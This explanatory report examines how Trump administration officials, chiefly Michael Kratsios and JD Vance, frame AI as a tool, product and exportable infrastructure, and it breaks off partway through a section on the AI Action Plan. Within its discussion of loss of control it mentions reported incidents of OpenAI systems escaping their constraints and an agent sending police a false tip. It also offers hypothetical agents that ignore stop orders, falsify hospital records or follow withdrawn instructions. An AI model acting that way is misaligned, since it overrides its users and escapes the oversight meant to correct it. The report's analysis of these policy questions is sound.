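# AI as a tool and infrastructure, not an autonomous agent, in Trump administration rhetoric

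## What does it mean to say that the administration frames AI as a tool?

Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, the officials who speak for his administration on artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly described it as something that American companies build and that people own and use. In a typical example, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "these tools, used well, will unlock new knowledge of our world" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In this tool framing, people are always the ones who act. It leaves out the possibility, which worries some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies, that AI systems may come to act against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

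Kratsios's sentence assumes that someone is using the tool. The wording "used well" implies that the outcome depends on the user, so if things go badly, a person used the tool badly. When he spoke of danger in New Delhi, he also had human misuse in mind. He feared that officials acting in the name of safety would make it more likely that someone uses AI for "tyrannical control". Yet in the same speech he announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, meant to give the public confidence in AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The assumption is therefore a habit of wording, not a denial that such systems exist.

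### Product, infrastructure and tool

Officials mix several descriptions of AI, sometimes within a sentence. In April 2025, Kratsios urged the government to adopt the "products and tools made by American builders" and soon afterwards spoke of spreading "the American tech stack around the world" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, 2025). Each of the words "product", "tool" and "stack" implies that a different person is responsible when something goes wrong, although they sound like synonyms here.

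Calling AI a product implies that the firm that makes and sells it must answer for its defects. Scott Kupor talked about AI this way in October 2026. He directs the federal personnel office and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had just set up to coordinate federal AI policy. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said that developers must test their products before release, and he pointed to existing product-liability law. He added that companies should take their legal duties seriously if they believe they are releasing harmful products they cannot control. Describing AI as a product can therefore include a worry about control, since a product such as a car with failing brakes can injure people even when its user has done nothing wrong.

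The infrastructure description centers on the "AI stack", the layers from which companies build AI services: chips, data centers and power, models, and applications. Kratsios said in July 2025 that the United States has the best cloud companies, chips, models and applications, and that "all those together create the AI stack" (GovCIO Media, *White House Science Chief*). That September, he described AI to a Senate subcommittee as an investment in "concrete and steel and critical minerals" (*AI’ve Got a Plan*, 2025). On this description, AI resembles a railway or a power grid, and the questions are who builds it, who pays for it, and whose version the rest of the world comes to depend on. In New Delhi, Kratsios told his foreign audience, "They build it; it's yours," referring to American companies.

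To call AI a tool is to treat it as something a person uses. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), Kratsios talked of giving "these tools to American entrepreneurs" and the best possible tools to soldiers. He also said the administration prefers use-case regulation, in which the agency already responsible for a field regulates AI applications in that field. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate an AI medical diagnostic, and the Federal Aviation Administration a commercial drone. His interviewer, Julia Boorstin, asked where a chatbot belongs, since it has no single use. Kratsios replied that health uses fall to the Food and Drug Administration, and that existing criminal law covers crimes people commit with a chatbot. Both parts of his answer assume that a person is using the chatbot for some purpose.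 But he also said the government needs the capacity to test models for cyber, biological and nuclear threats, which is a concern about what a model can do regardless of who uses it.

### What framing means

The administration can frame AI as a tool and still describe it accurately. The standard definition of framing in communication research comes from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text than the rest. The selection promotes some combination of a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example from the Cold War, American reporters treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

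A frame can influence people's choices even when every statement in it is true. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When they described the same option as 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it. Entman concludes that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes.

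His four functions are easy to fill in for the administration:

- The problem is slow adoption and Chinese competition. Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck" in New Delhi, and in Austin he described China as a geopolitical rival and technological competitor.
- The cause is regulation and fear. He accused the Biden administration of "a spirit of fear", and international forums of keeping up an atmosphere of it.
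- The judgement is optimistic. Kratsios told the Senate, and later the House, that the administration approaches AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness".
- The remedy is to build, adopt and export. Asked what winning the AI race means, he said he always gives the same answer: "adoption, adoption, adoption".

These parts support one another. If the problem is that people use AI too little, then a rule that slows its use looks like part of the problem, whatever its purpose. Kratsios makes an exception for safeguards that earn public trust, such as protections for children, but in New Delhi he justified them as a way to increase adoption.

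### The rival description

The competing account treats AI as a potential independent agent. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through software or other tools. For example, an agent can compare flights, pick one and pay for it, while a chatbot only suggests flights. Agents can produce odd results. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press mentions one that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

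Misuse is harm done by a person who uses AI for a bad purpose, such as a scammer who has a chatbot write letters to pensioners. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot readily be corrected or stopped. For example, an agent told to tidy a woman's inbox might delete emails she wanted and keep deleting after she orders it to stop. Loss of control requires both conditions, so a wrongly booked flight that the traveler can cancel is only a mistake.

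The difference matters for policy because when someone misuses AI, there is a person to hold responsible. According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse the technology. That is a reasonable answer to the case of the swindler, but much less of one to the case of the inbox or to the incidents AFP describes in the same report, in which autonomous OpenAI systems escaped their constraints.

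Two further terms describe how capable AI might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. A single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software as well as the people who now do those jobs. Superintelligence would far exceed people in nearly every intellectual task, much as chess programs already outplay every human at chess. The capitalized term "Super Intelligence" (SI) has been the administration's official name for AI of every kind since 29 September 2026, so it is broader than either of these terms.

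The rival frame has the same four parts: a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, an article from the progressive news site Common Dreams, collects several versions of it. The problem is that people may lose control of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, attributes this risk to systems that improve themselves without constraint, and he argues that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. The critics disagree about the remedy. Wang wants the industry to depart from its default path, while Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

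This account is also selective, with little about the benefits of AI or the downsides of delaying it. The two frames also differ on competition with China. Officials treat it as a problem that faster building will solve, while opponents of an AI race treat racing as a cause of the danger.

### Who speaks for the administration

Kratsios has been the most consistent voice. He was director of OSTP and assistant to the president for science and technology when he testified to a House subcommittee in January 2026 (*Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). He was still director in November, when Donovan (2026) disputed his account of American science in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and, as Kratsios later put it, tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

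David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the first White House "AI czar". Trump announced the appointment in December 2024, and the formal title, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, appears in Trump's first AI order (Federal Register, 2025). Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reports that on 26 March 2026 he said he was stepping down, having reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a status that federal rules limit to 130 days of work in 12 months. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and in October AFP reported that he was still advising Trump on AI. But he is no longer a reliable guide to the official line. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he has backed industry leaders' warnings about AI and the idea of a slowdown.

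Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI policy adviser, helped shape the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Krishnan would leave at the end of June 2026 to start an outside policy institution, and the Associated Press confirmed in November that he had left.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its head is Jay Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who became director of national intelligence on 3 August. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* lists its three other leaders as Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

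The choice of an intelligence chief moves AI toward national security, where threats usually come from an adversary. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* describes Clayton's task as planning for "SI-enabled threats". The phrase most naturally means threats from other people using AI, so even here AI is treated as a tool.

### The texts and their limits

Speeches, testimony and orders show what officials chose to say, which may differ from what they privately believed. Entman distinguishes the frame in a text from the frame in the speaker's mind, and adds that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. What officials say also depends on the occasion. Kratsios went to New Delhi partly to promote American exports, and an official who feared losing control of AI would have had good reason not to mention that fear there.

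The main texts from January 2025 onward are these:

- January 2025: Trump's order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, with "global AI dominance" as its stated policy.
- February 2025: Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit.
- 14 April 2025: Kratsios's speech in Austin on American innovation.
- 23 July 2025: the AI Action Plan, with orders on "woke AI", data-center permits and exports of the AI stack.
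- 30 July 2025: Kratsios's discussion of the plan at a Washington think tank, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).
- 10 September 2025: Kratsios's Senate testimony.
- December 2025: Trump's order against state AI laws that the administration considers onerous.
- 14 January 2026: Kratsios's House testimony.
- February 2026: Kratsios's speech in New Delhi.
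- March 2026: the White House's AI policy framework, its proposal for a federal law.
- May 2026: Kratsios's interview at the Milken Institute.
- June 2026: Kratsios's speech to students on making a "magical technology" understandable, in IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026).
- June 2026: Trump's order to give the government more visibility into AI models before release, as described in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.
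- August 2026: the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Trump's order renaming AI, and a voluntary safety accord with six companies, both covered in El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.
- 4 October 2026: Trump's post announcing the Super Intelligence Force.
- 12 October 2026: Kupor's CNBC interview on AI products and liability.
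- October 2026: Kratsios's *New York Times* interview with the economist Tyler Cowen.
- 4 November 2026: Michael's promise to publish the laws that already apply to AI companies, in Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

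## How does Michael Kratsios describe AI?

Kratsios consistently described AI as a tool for about a year and a half, to very different audiences. He mostly talked about building, using, owning, adopting and exporting it. When AI was the subject of a sentence, it usually did something for people, such as raising productivity. His views on exports and regulation follow fairly directly from this framing.

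### His vocabulary from April 2025 to June 2026

Kratsios's April 2025 speech in Austin was about American technology in general, including AI, rockets and nuclear power. "Our technologies permit us to manipulate time and space," he said. He seems to have meant something fairly ordinary, since his next sentence is about shrinking distances, making things grow and improving productivity. In his wording, the American people do the manipulating and technology only makes it possible. He also said there is "nothing predestined about technological progress", because it depends on what men and women choose to do. He mentioned large language models, the systems behind chatbots, once, as something that astonishes people.

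In August, Kratsios came closer to saying what AI is. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told ministers in Incheon, South Korea, that he was there to discuss technology "ready for application today", not whatever may arise tomorrow. He said the new industrial revolution is "not the frontier AI systems themselves, but what our peoples will do with them". (Frontier systems are the most capable ones of their time.) He described AI more actively when he said it may "retrieve forgotten things and point our eyes to the unnoticed", though people still do the looking. When he wondered where AI "takes us next", he answered that inventors will show us.

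In his written testimony to the Senate that September, Kratsios cited self-driving vehicles and language models in legislative offices as cutting-edge products that Americans could adopt. He counted self-driving cars as products even though they choose their own route and speed. When Senator Eric Schmitt complained at the hearing that ChatGPT gave politically slanted answers, Kratsios replied that the government would buy only models that are "truth seeking and accurate". The phrase comes close to treating a model as an agent, because seeking truth is an aim, but Kratsios was describing a purchasing standard.

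In January 2026, Kratsios told a House subcommittee that the Genesis Mission, a federal project that combines government datasets with supercomputers, will "help America's scientists automate experiment design". Designing experiments is a large part of a scientist's work, and he describes scientists as automating it rather than AI as taking over some of it.

The clearest exception comes from a February 2026 interview with Tanvi Ratna for Fox News. Kratsios said that the next wave of innovation will center on AI agents, and that shared standards would improve how they "communicate and orchestrate their actions". This describes the agents as acting and coordinating with one another, and mentions no people. His concern was whether agents from different makers can work together securely, not whether they will do as people ask.

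In June 2026, Kratsios told the student winners of a White House competition that AI is "a magical technology, but it can and needs to be demystified". IANS reports that the students had produced more than 2,500 projects, including tools to make local government more efficient and to protect neighborhoods from hazardous chemicals. For Kratsios, demystifying AI means showing young people that they can make something useful with it. An AI researcher might use the same word to mean working out why a model behaves as it does, which is a different task and not yet finished.

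### The layers of the AI stack

Kratsios gave his simplest account of the AI stack on Fox Business in May 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump science director says US ‘dominating’ China in AI battle* (2025), he named three layers and said that the United States leads in all of them:

- Chips are the processors that carry out the calculations. His example was Nvidia.
- Models are the trained systems that run on those chips and produce text, computer code or predictions. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok, which is Elon Musk's chatbot.
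- Applications are "how companies, and governments, and many others actually use those models".

Kratsios's list of the layers in the AI stack varies. In the Senate he called the middle layer "the algorithms", and on other occasions he has added cloud companies, which rent out computing power. He stressed the physical side to Ratna: "The AI stack is tangible: data centers, semiconductors, power generation."

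One of his examples shows how each layer serves the one above it. At CSIS in July 2025, he talked about governments using AI for taxes, health records and small things such as a permit for a campsite in a national park. Suppose a camper types "Two tents, somewhere near the lake, this weekend" into the park's booking page, which is the application. The page passes the message to a model, which works out the dates and the kind of site the camper wants. The model runs on chips in a data center, which needs a power supply.

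An AI agent is harder to place in this scheme. Software that books the campsite, rents the tents and cancels the camper's Friday meetings is an application, but it also operates other applications, so it partly fills the role Kratsios gives the user.

### From stack to export package

The idea of selling the whole stack at once came from a failure in Trump's first term. As US chief technology officer, Kratsios spent much of his time urging foreign ministers to remove telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. He told CSIS that many refused, even though he thought the Western equipment was better, because the United States could not put together an attractive package. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, added that China sells ready-to-run systems, while American sellers left the customer to assemble the pieces.

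Kratsios thinks the stakes are higher with AI. A government that uses AI for public services will feed its citizens' tax and health records into a model, and he said it would be "a huge problem" if that model did not come from America. He also thinks most governments need help buying AI. The head of technology at an American company knows how to use competition between Amazon, Google and Microsoft to get a better deal on cloud services, but a technology minister does not do this every day and may know only that the country wants "AI".

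Trump's order of 23 July 2025, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces in full, turns the stack into something a minister can buy. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages, and every package must have five parts:

- hardware, data storage, cloud services and networking
- data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the data that models learn from
- AI models and systems
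- measures to keep the models and systems secure
- applications for particular uses, such as education, healthcare or farming

The companies must also name the countries or regions they want to sell to, say who will build, own and run the data centers, list the federal help they want, and comply with export controls. Commerce then chooses the best proposals, in consultation with OSTP and the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and designates them "priority AI export packages".

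That status gives the companies access to federal financing, which the order lists as direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which typically protects an investor against events such as war or seizure of property. At CSIS, Kratsios said American development lenders have years of practice with "hard infrastructure", such as a foreign airline's new plane or the construction of a port. He wants them to treat the stack the same way, from the chips up to the algorithms. A bank can finance a port because the port is durable and has an owner and a predictable use, and the package is an attempt to give AI those qualities too.

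ExecutiveGov's *Kratsios Cites US AI Adoption Initiatives at India Summit* (2026) says Commerce launched the program in October 2025. But in January 2026 Kratsios told the House that the request for proposals and a "formal launch" were still to come, so the October step was presumably preparatory. In New Delhi the following month, he announced new lenders, including a fund at the World Bank, and a Tech Corps of volunteers within the Peace Corps who would help countries use the technology. He also announced a National Champions Initiative, which lets companies from the buying country supply parts of the package. This addresses an obvious complaint from India and others that buying American means giving up on an industry of their own.

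### "They build it; it's yours"

Kratsios led a delegation to New Delhi, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). His speech there was mainly about sovereignty, which he defined as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". On this view, a sovereign country does not need to invent or manufacture the technology and can buy the best parts now while its own companies catch up. Kratsios argued that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country because the AI stack is too complex.

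Kratsios promised buyers ownership: "They build it; it's yours." American companies would build the data centers, and the buyer would own them. He also listed what might worry a buyer: hidden backdoors in the equipment, dependence on one seller, sensitive data leaving the country, and models with somebody else's politics built in. These worries are sensible, and in each, another person or government gains power over the buyer.

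When Kratsios uses the word "control" in his speeches, he always means control by some people over other people, or by a country over its equipment. In New Delhi he promised systems "within your borders, under your control" and warned against "centralized control" and "tyrannical control". In Incheon he warned against "technocratic control".

What Kratsios calls sovereignty does not ensure that an AI system follows its owner's instructions. Suppose a health ministry buys a package and owns every server in it. It sets up an agent to manage hospital waiting lists and instructs it never to remove a patient without a doctor's approval. The agent shortens the lists anyway by marking untreated patients as treated. No foreign power has interfered and no data has left the country, so the ministry still has everything that Kratsios calls sovereignty. Ownership does help, because the ministry can switch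 off its own server more easily than one in another country, but somebody first has to notice that something is wrong.

Even if the slogan is only a promise about property, it goes further than the policy. The order requires companies to state who will own and operate the data centers, but it doesn't require the buyer to do either. An American firm could own a data center and rent out its computing capacity. Kratsios also describes the goal differently to different audiences. In New Delhi he offered partners "strategic autonomy". Three months later, at the Milken Institute, he asked how to make sure that countries in the Global South are "actually reliant on the American tech stack". He could reconcile the two by saying that every country relies on somebody and that America is the safest choice. He made roughly that argument in Incheon, where he said that American respect for property rights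 and freedom, and even Americans' fondness for "endless lawsuits", would protect his audience's sovereignty.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* raises a different objection, that some dangers cross borders. Its examples include a pandemic caused by a weapon that someone abroad designs with AI, and a cyberthreat that copies itself and adapts without human direction. A country could own all the AI inside its borders and still suffer from either. Kratsios would probably reply that governments can talk to one another without a world regulator. He had already rejected UN direction of American policy in a September 2025 speech to the Security Council. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises that speech as respectful but firm.

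### Why he wants to regulate uses

Kratsios argued at CSIS that if AI is something people use in a particular field, the experts in that field are the natural people to regulate it. He compared AI to the electronics in cars. Federal officials regulated vehicle safety long before cars were full of electronics. When the electronics arrived, the same officials learned about them, and nobody needed a separate regulator for car computers. He expects agencies to learn about AI the same way, with companies pushing them to keep up.

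Kratsios contrasted this with the European Union's single AI law, which covers every field. Allen compared that to having "computer rules", and Kratsios liked the comparison better than his own wording. He also objected to President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to report models to the government if training them took more than a set amount of computation. Kratsios said that the threshold was arbitrary and that models had already passed it. The disagreement is also about where the risk comes from. A rule about training applies before anyone has decided what the model is for, so it treats the model itself as a possible source of danger. Use-case regulation is based on the view that the risk arises mainly when somebody applies the model to something.

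The approach works well for both of the examples Kratsios gave at the Milken Institute. One was an AI medical diagnostic. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices. If software examines photographs of moles for signs of cancer, for example, the agency can check how many cancers it misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags, as it would with other diagnostics. It doesn't need a general theory of AI to judge the results.

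When AI is regulated by use, the Federal Aviation Administration handles delivery drones. It can ask whether a drone keeps clear of other aircraft and what it does when it loses its radio link. The second question is about control, so regulating by use still leaves room for concern about machines that act alone. Kratsios also told the Senate about a drone program from Trump's first term, a "sandbox" in which companies could test drones under relaxed rules. He said the program produced the data behind a new aviation rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. This is good evidence for his approach, at least for a machine that does one kind of thing.

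A general-purpose agent can do many kinds of tasks. Imagine a man who goes abroad for a month and asks an agent to look after his elderly mother's affairs. It reorders her heart medicine at last year's dose, sells some of her shares to pay for it, and hires a driver to take her to a clinic she no longer attends. Health regulators may have jurisdiction over the first mistake, financial regulators over the second, and transport authorities perhaps over the third. But the agent made all three mistakes because it kept following instructions the man had withdrawn. Each agency would see one odd incident in its own field, and none would have the job of examining the agent.

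Kratsios has not said which agency would be responsible for such a system. He came closest at the Milken Institute, when he said of chatbots that officials should first look at existing law and then think about "what else needs to be added". That allows for new rules. Many existing laws also apply in every field. At Kratsios's Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that judges already apply consumer-protection, negligence and copyright law to cases involving AI. The mother could perhaps sue the agent's maker, but only after the harm, whereas a drug regulator's main advantage is that it can act before harm occurs.

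The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, studies models whatever their use. Kratsios told CSIS that CAISI's role is the "measurement science of models", meaning that it should work out how to test them. It could develop a test for whether an agent stops when told to. But a standards body does not license products or order recalls, so another agency would have to act on the result. The White House seems unlikely to do so. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether an "AI Czar" would grant exemptions from regulation under the sandbox plan, Kratsios told her that this "sits with the agencies".

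Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Kratsios in January 2026 whether federal agencies were still paying for Grok after it had generated sexual images, reportedly including some of children. Kratsios answered that he had no personal involvement in that purchase, and he would not say whether he had recently discussed the matter with the president or the Justice Department. He may have had no authority over it. Still, the case involved federal purchasing, criminal law and child protection, and the government's main official for AI policy identified none of these as his responsibility.

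Kratsios's view of state laws is also in some tension with this approach. He objects to different AI rules in 50 states because a startup cannot afford the lawyers to follow them all, while a giant company can. A startup selling a general-purpose agent might face the same trouble with a dozen federal agencies. At the Milken Institute, Julia Boorstin asked him how he prevents agencies from having different rules and standards. He talked about a yearly memo on research spending and about national strategies that direct the agencies. These may help agencies coordinate, but neither establishes who is responsible for the man's agent.

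### Adoption as the measure of winning

Kratsios defines winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption". He told the Milken Institute that America wins by "having Americans and the world using our technology". He wants government, industry and consumers to use American technology, and other countries to use it instead of an adversary's. He did not mention building the most capable model or reaching AGI first. In Incheon, he compared the AI race to the Space Race but said that the AI race "has no finish line".

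Kratsios expects early customers to attract later ones. In the Senate, he described AI as an ecosystem that grows with its developers. If programmers in a country build their farming and banking applications on American models and chips, the next programmers will probably do the same. He thinks no country has yet set the standard, and he wants American technology in place around the world before China can export chips in large numbers. This is a good argument for moving quickly if changing suppliers later is expensive.

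By this measure America is doing well. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. He has named different main obstacles on different occasions. At the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas on 7 January 2026, he named infrastructure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). In New Delhi a month later, he called adoption "the critical bottleneck". The two views are compatible, because data centers limit how much AI companies can supply and adoption determines how much of it people use. When Allen asked at CSIS how he would know that the country was building fast enough, Kratsios proposed tracking the time from a permit application to the start of construction.

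The number of people using AI doesn't show how much control they have given it. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as one who lets an agent run the stockroom, set prices and pay suppliers, though the second has handed over far more and can lose far more if the agent misbehaves. Kratsios argues that safeguards earn trust and so raise adoption. That gives companies a reason to prevent the failures customers hear about, but less reason to look for others.

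### AGI, autonomy and loss of control

Kratsios does not discuss AGI, or AI systems escaping human control, in the Austin, Incheon or New Delhi speeches, in his two prepared statements to Congress, or in the published transcript of the Milken interview. At CSIS, when asked about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, he spoke of "existential risk", mainly to say that it should not drive policy. The machines he mentions that act by themselves are self-driving vehicles, drones, or agents that need common standards.

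These texts are a small part of what Kratsios has said in public, and most are prepared remarks to investors, legislators or foreign customers. He has also answered many questions from members of Congress and gave Tyler Cowen an interview in October 2026. The texts therefore cannot show that he has never addressed loss of control, let alone that he thinks it is impossible.

In his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Kratsios talked about "superintelligence" throughout. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that this word should replace "artificial intelligence", and Kratsios used it in that sense. He still described the technology as something that "sovereign nations" adopt and "responsible companies" build, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

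In the same speech he said that the government had worked with leading AI companies to test new model capabilities and clarified the law enforcement tools for dealing with "harmful uses of superintelligence". Those tools are for people who misuse a model, though the testing could in principle reveal one that resists control. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global bodies. Earlier in the session, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the Council for international cooperation on the risks. Kratsios told the other governments to regulate for their own people, as Congress would for Americans.

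## How did AI become a tool of the American worker?

The administration promised foreign governments that they could own the AI they bought, and American workers that AI would make them more productive without taking their jobs. Vice President Vance made the promise to workers at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after he took office, and defended it to technology investors in March. Kratsios made the same argument in April, and the White House included it in the AI Action Plan in July. But calling AI a tool does not show that jobs are safe, because if a tool lets one person do the work of two, the employer can either keep both and sell more or lay one off.

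### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He thought that such conferences were often too risk-averse about new technology, and he made four main points:

- American AI will remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States will be the partner other countries prefer.
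- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off.
- AI must be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
- The administration will keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it creates jobs in the United States.

Much of the speech was about regulation. Vance complained about the European Union's rules on online content and its privacy law, which he said burdens small firms with endless compliance costs. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a sensible question, though the answer can be both. A requirement to test models before release might cost a startup proportionally more than it costs Google and still prevent an accident.

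Vance said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. He later added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". The Associated Press (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and noted that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement but the United States did not.

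The dangers Vance did discuss came from people, mainly authoritarian governments that steal AI and use it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword the day before. He said weapons like it are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands", then compared them to AI. The comparison fits the tool framing because a sword does nothing until someone uses it.

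His strongest claim about workers was that AI "will never replace human beings". Later in the speech he was more careful. He refused to view AI as "purely disruptive" or as something that will "inevitably automate away our labor force", which does not rule out its automating some jobs. He also said that almost all of the most immediate applications supplement people's work, which is a claim only about the near future. A listener could accept both later statements and still expect AI to replace many people within ten years.

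Vance also argued that AI depends on people who work with their hands. Somebody has to build the power plants, and medical AI needs data from doctors and nurses. This is true, but a hospital could train a system on ten years of nurses' notes and then hire fewer nurses.

He promised that workers would share the gains through higher wages and better benefits. Schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools, and workers would have "a seat at the table" in every major federal policy decision.

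### The argument about cheap labor

After the Paris speech, a journalist suggested that it had exposed a tension in Trump's coalition between "techno-optimists" and the "populist right". Vance (2025) replied in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* that he was "a proud member of both tribes" and that the supposed conflict rested on a faulty premise. He spoke on 18 March at an event organized by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so most of his listeners were presumably techno-optimists.

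Vance's main example was the cash machine. He said that many people in the 1970s feared it would replace bank tellers, but that it made tellers more productive, and that more people now work in customer service in the financial sector than when the machine arrived. He conceded that their jobs are slightly different. His comparison also shifts from tellers to everyone in financial customer service, a larger group that can grow while the number of tellers falls.

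Most of the speech was about globalization, and Vance said American leaders had made two mistakes about it over 40 years. They assumed that rich countries could keep designing products while poorer countries made them, but the manufacturing countries became good at design too. They also let companies depend on cheap labor, through factories abroad and immigration at home. Vance called cheap labor a crutch, and then a drug, because a company that can cut costs by paying people less has little reason to find a better way of working. He therefore presented tariffs and immigration enforcement as policies that would encourage innovation and thereby raise wages.

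The first step of this argument is plausible. Suppose a machine costs a farm $30,000 a year and does the work of one fruit picker. If pickers earn $25,000, the farm has no reason to buy the machine. If a shortage of immigrant workers pushes the wage up to $35,000, the machine saves the farm $5,000 a year.

However, the farm saves that money by employing one fewer picker. Vance came close to this point when he mentioned the claim that higher wages at McDonald's lead to more ordering kiosks. He declined to take a position on the minimum wage, but he said companies innovating "in the absence of cheap labor is a good thing". His argument is strongest where workers are scarce. If the farm could not find enough pickers, the machine fills a gap and nobody loses a job. The argument is less reassuring to someone who answers phones for an insurer that has plenty of applicants and now has a chatbot.

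Kratsios repeated the argument in Austin a month later and credited Vance with it. He said that American innovation has traditionally extended human ability "so that more people can do more". He also said that the country had used immigration and cheap labor as a substitute for better technology. He framed this as a choice of "technology or debt" and said America had repeatedly chosen debt. The country must adapt to new technology, he said, without "dis-inheriting the American worker", which acknowledges that technology could harm workers.

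### One message for investors and workers

The claim that AI is the worker's tool is politically useful because it gives two groups in Trump's coalition the same goal. Vance told the investors that working people and innovators "have the same enemy", by which he meant the old system of globalization and cheap labor. He offered lower taxes, less regulation and cheaper energy to technology companies, and tariffs, less competition from immigrants and higher pay to workers. Both groups can support the whole program if AI makes each worker more valuable, but the alliance is harder to maintain if AI replaces workers, because the companies' savings would then come from workers' lost wages.

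NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* describes the speech as an attempt to mend a split between techno-optimists such as Elon Musk and populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Vance described the populists' worries fairly sympathetically. He said they look at the past and see workers cut off from their jobs, communities and sense of purpose, and leaders who think welfare can replace a job.

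Vance also described a Silicon Valley dinner in 2016 or 2017, when he worked in the technology industry. At the dinner, he said he worried that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose, even if the economy produced enough money to support them. He asked the head of a multibillion-dollar company what would replace that sense of purpose. The executive answered "digital, fully immersive gaming", and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave.

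The story is a stronger objection to AI than Vance seems to have intended. It implies that job losses would be bad even if AI made everybody richer, so predicting growth is not enough to reassure the populists. Vance also has to be right that AI will not replace many workers.

A populist could also agree with everything Vance said about cheap labor and still oppose AI on the same grounds. Software that answers customers' questions for a few cents may tempt an employer even more than a call center abroad. Vance could reply that AI improves productivity, while cheap labor lets companies avoid improving it. That difference matters for the economy as a whole, but it does not help the workers the software replaces.

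### The AI Action Plan and training

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's statement that new technologies could "revolutionize the way we live and work". The law firm Fisher Phillips highlighted the plan's promises to workers in *America's AI Action Plan Promises Big Changes Across Industries*. The White House supports a "worker-first AI agenda", expects building AI infrastructure to create high-paying jobs, and says that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work", not replacing it. It also calls for a "serious workforce response" to the changes AI will bring.

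That response consists mostly of training and research:

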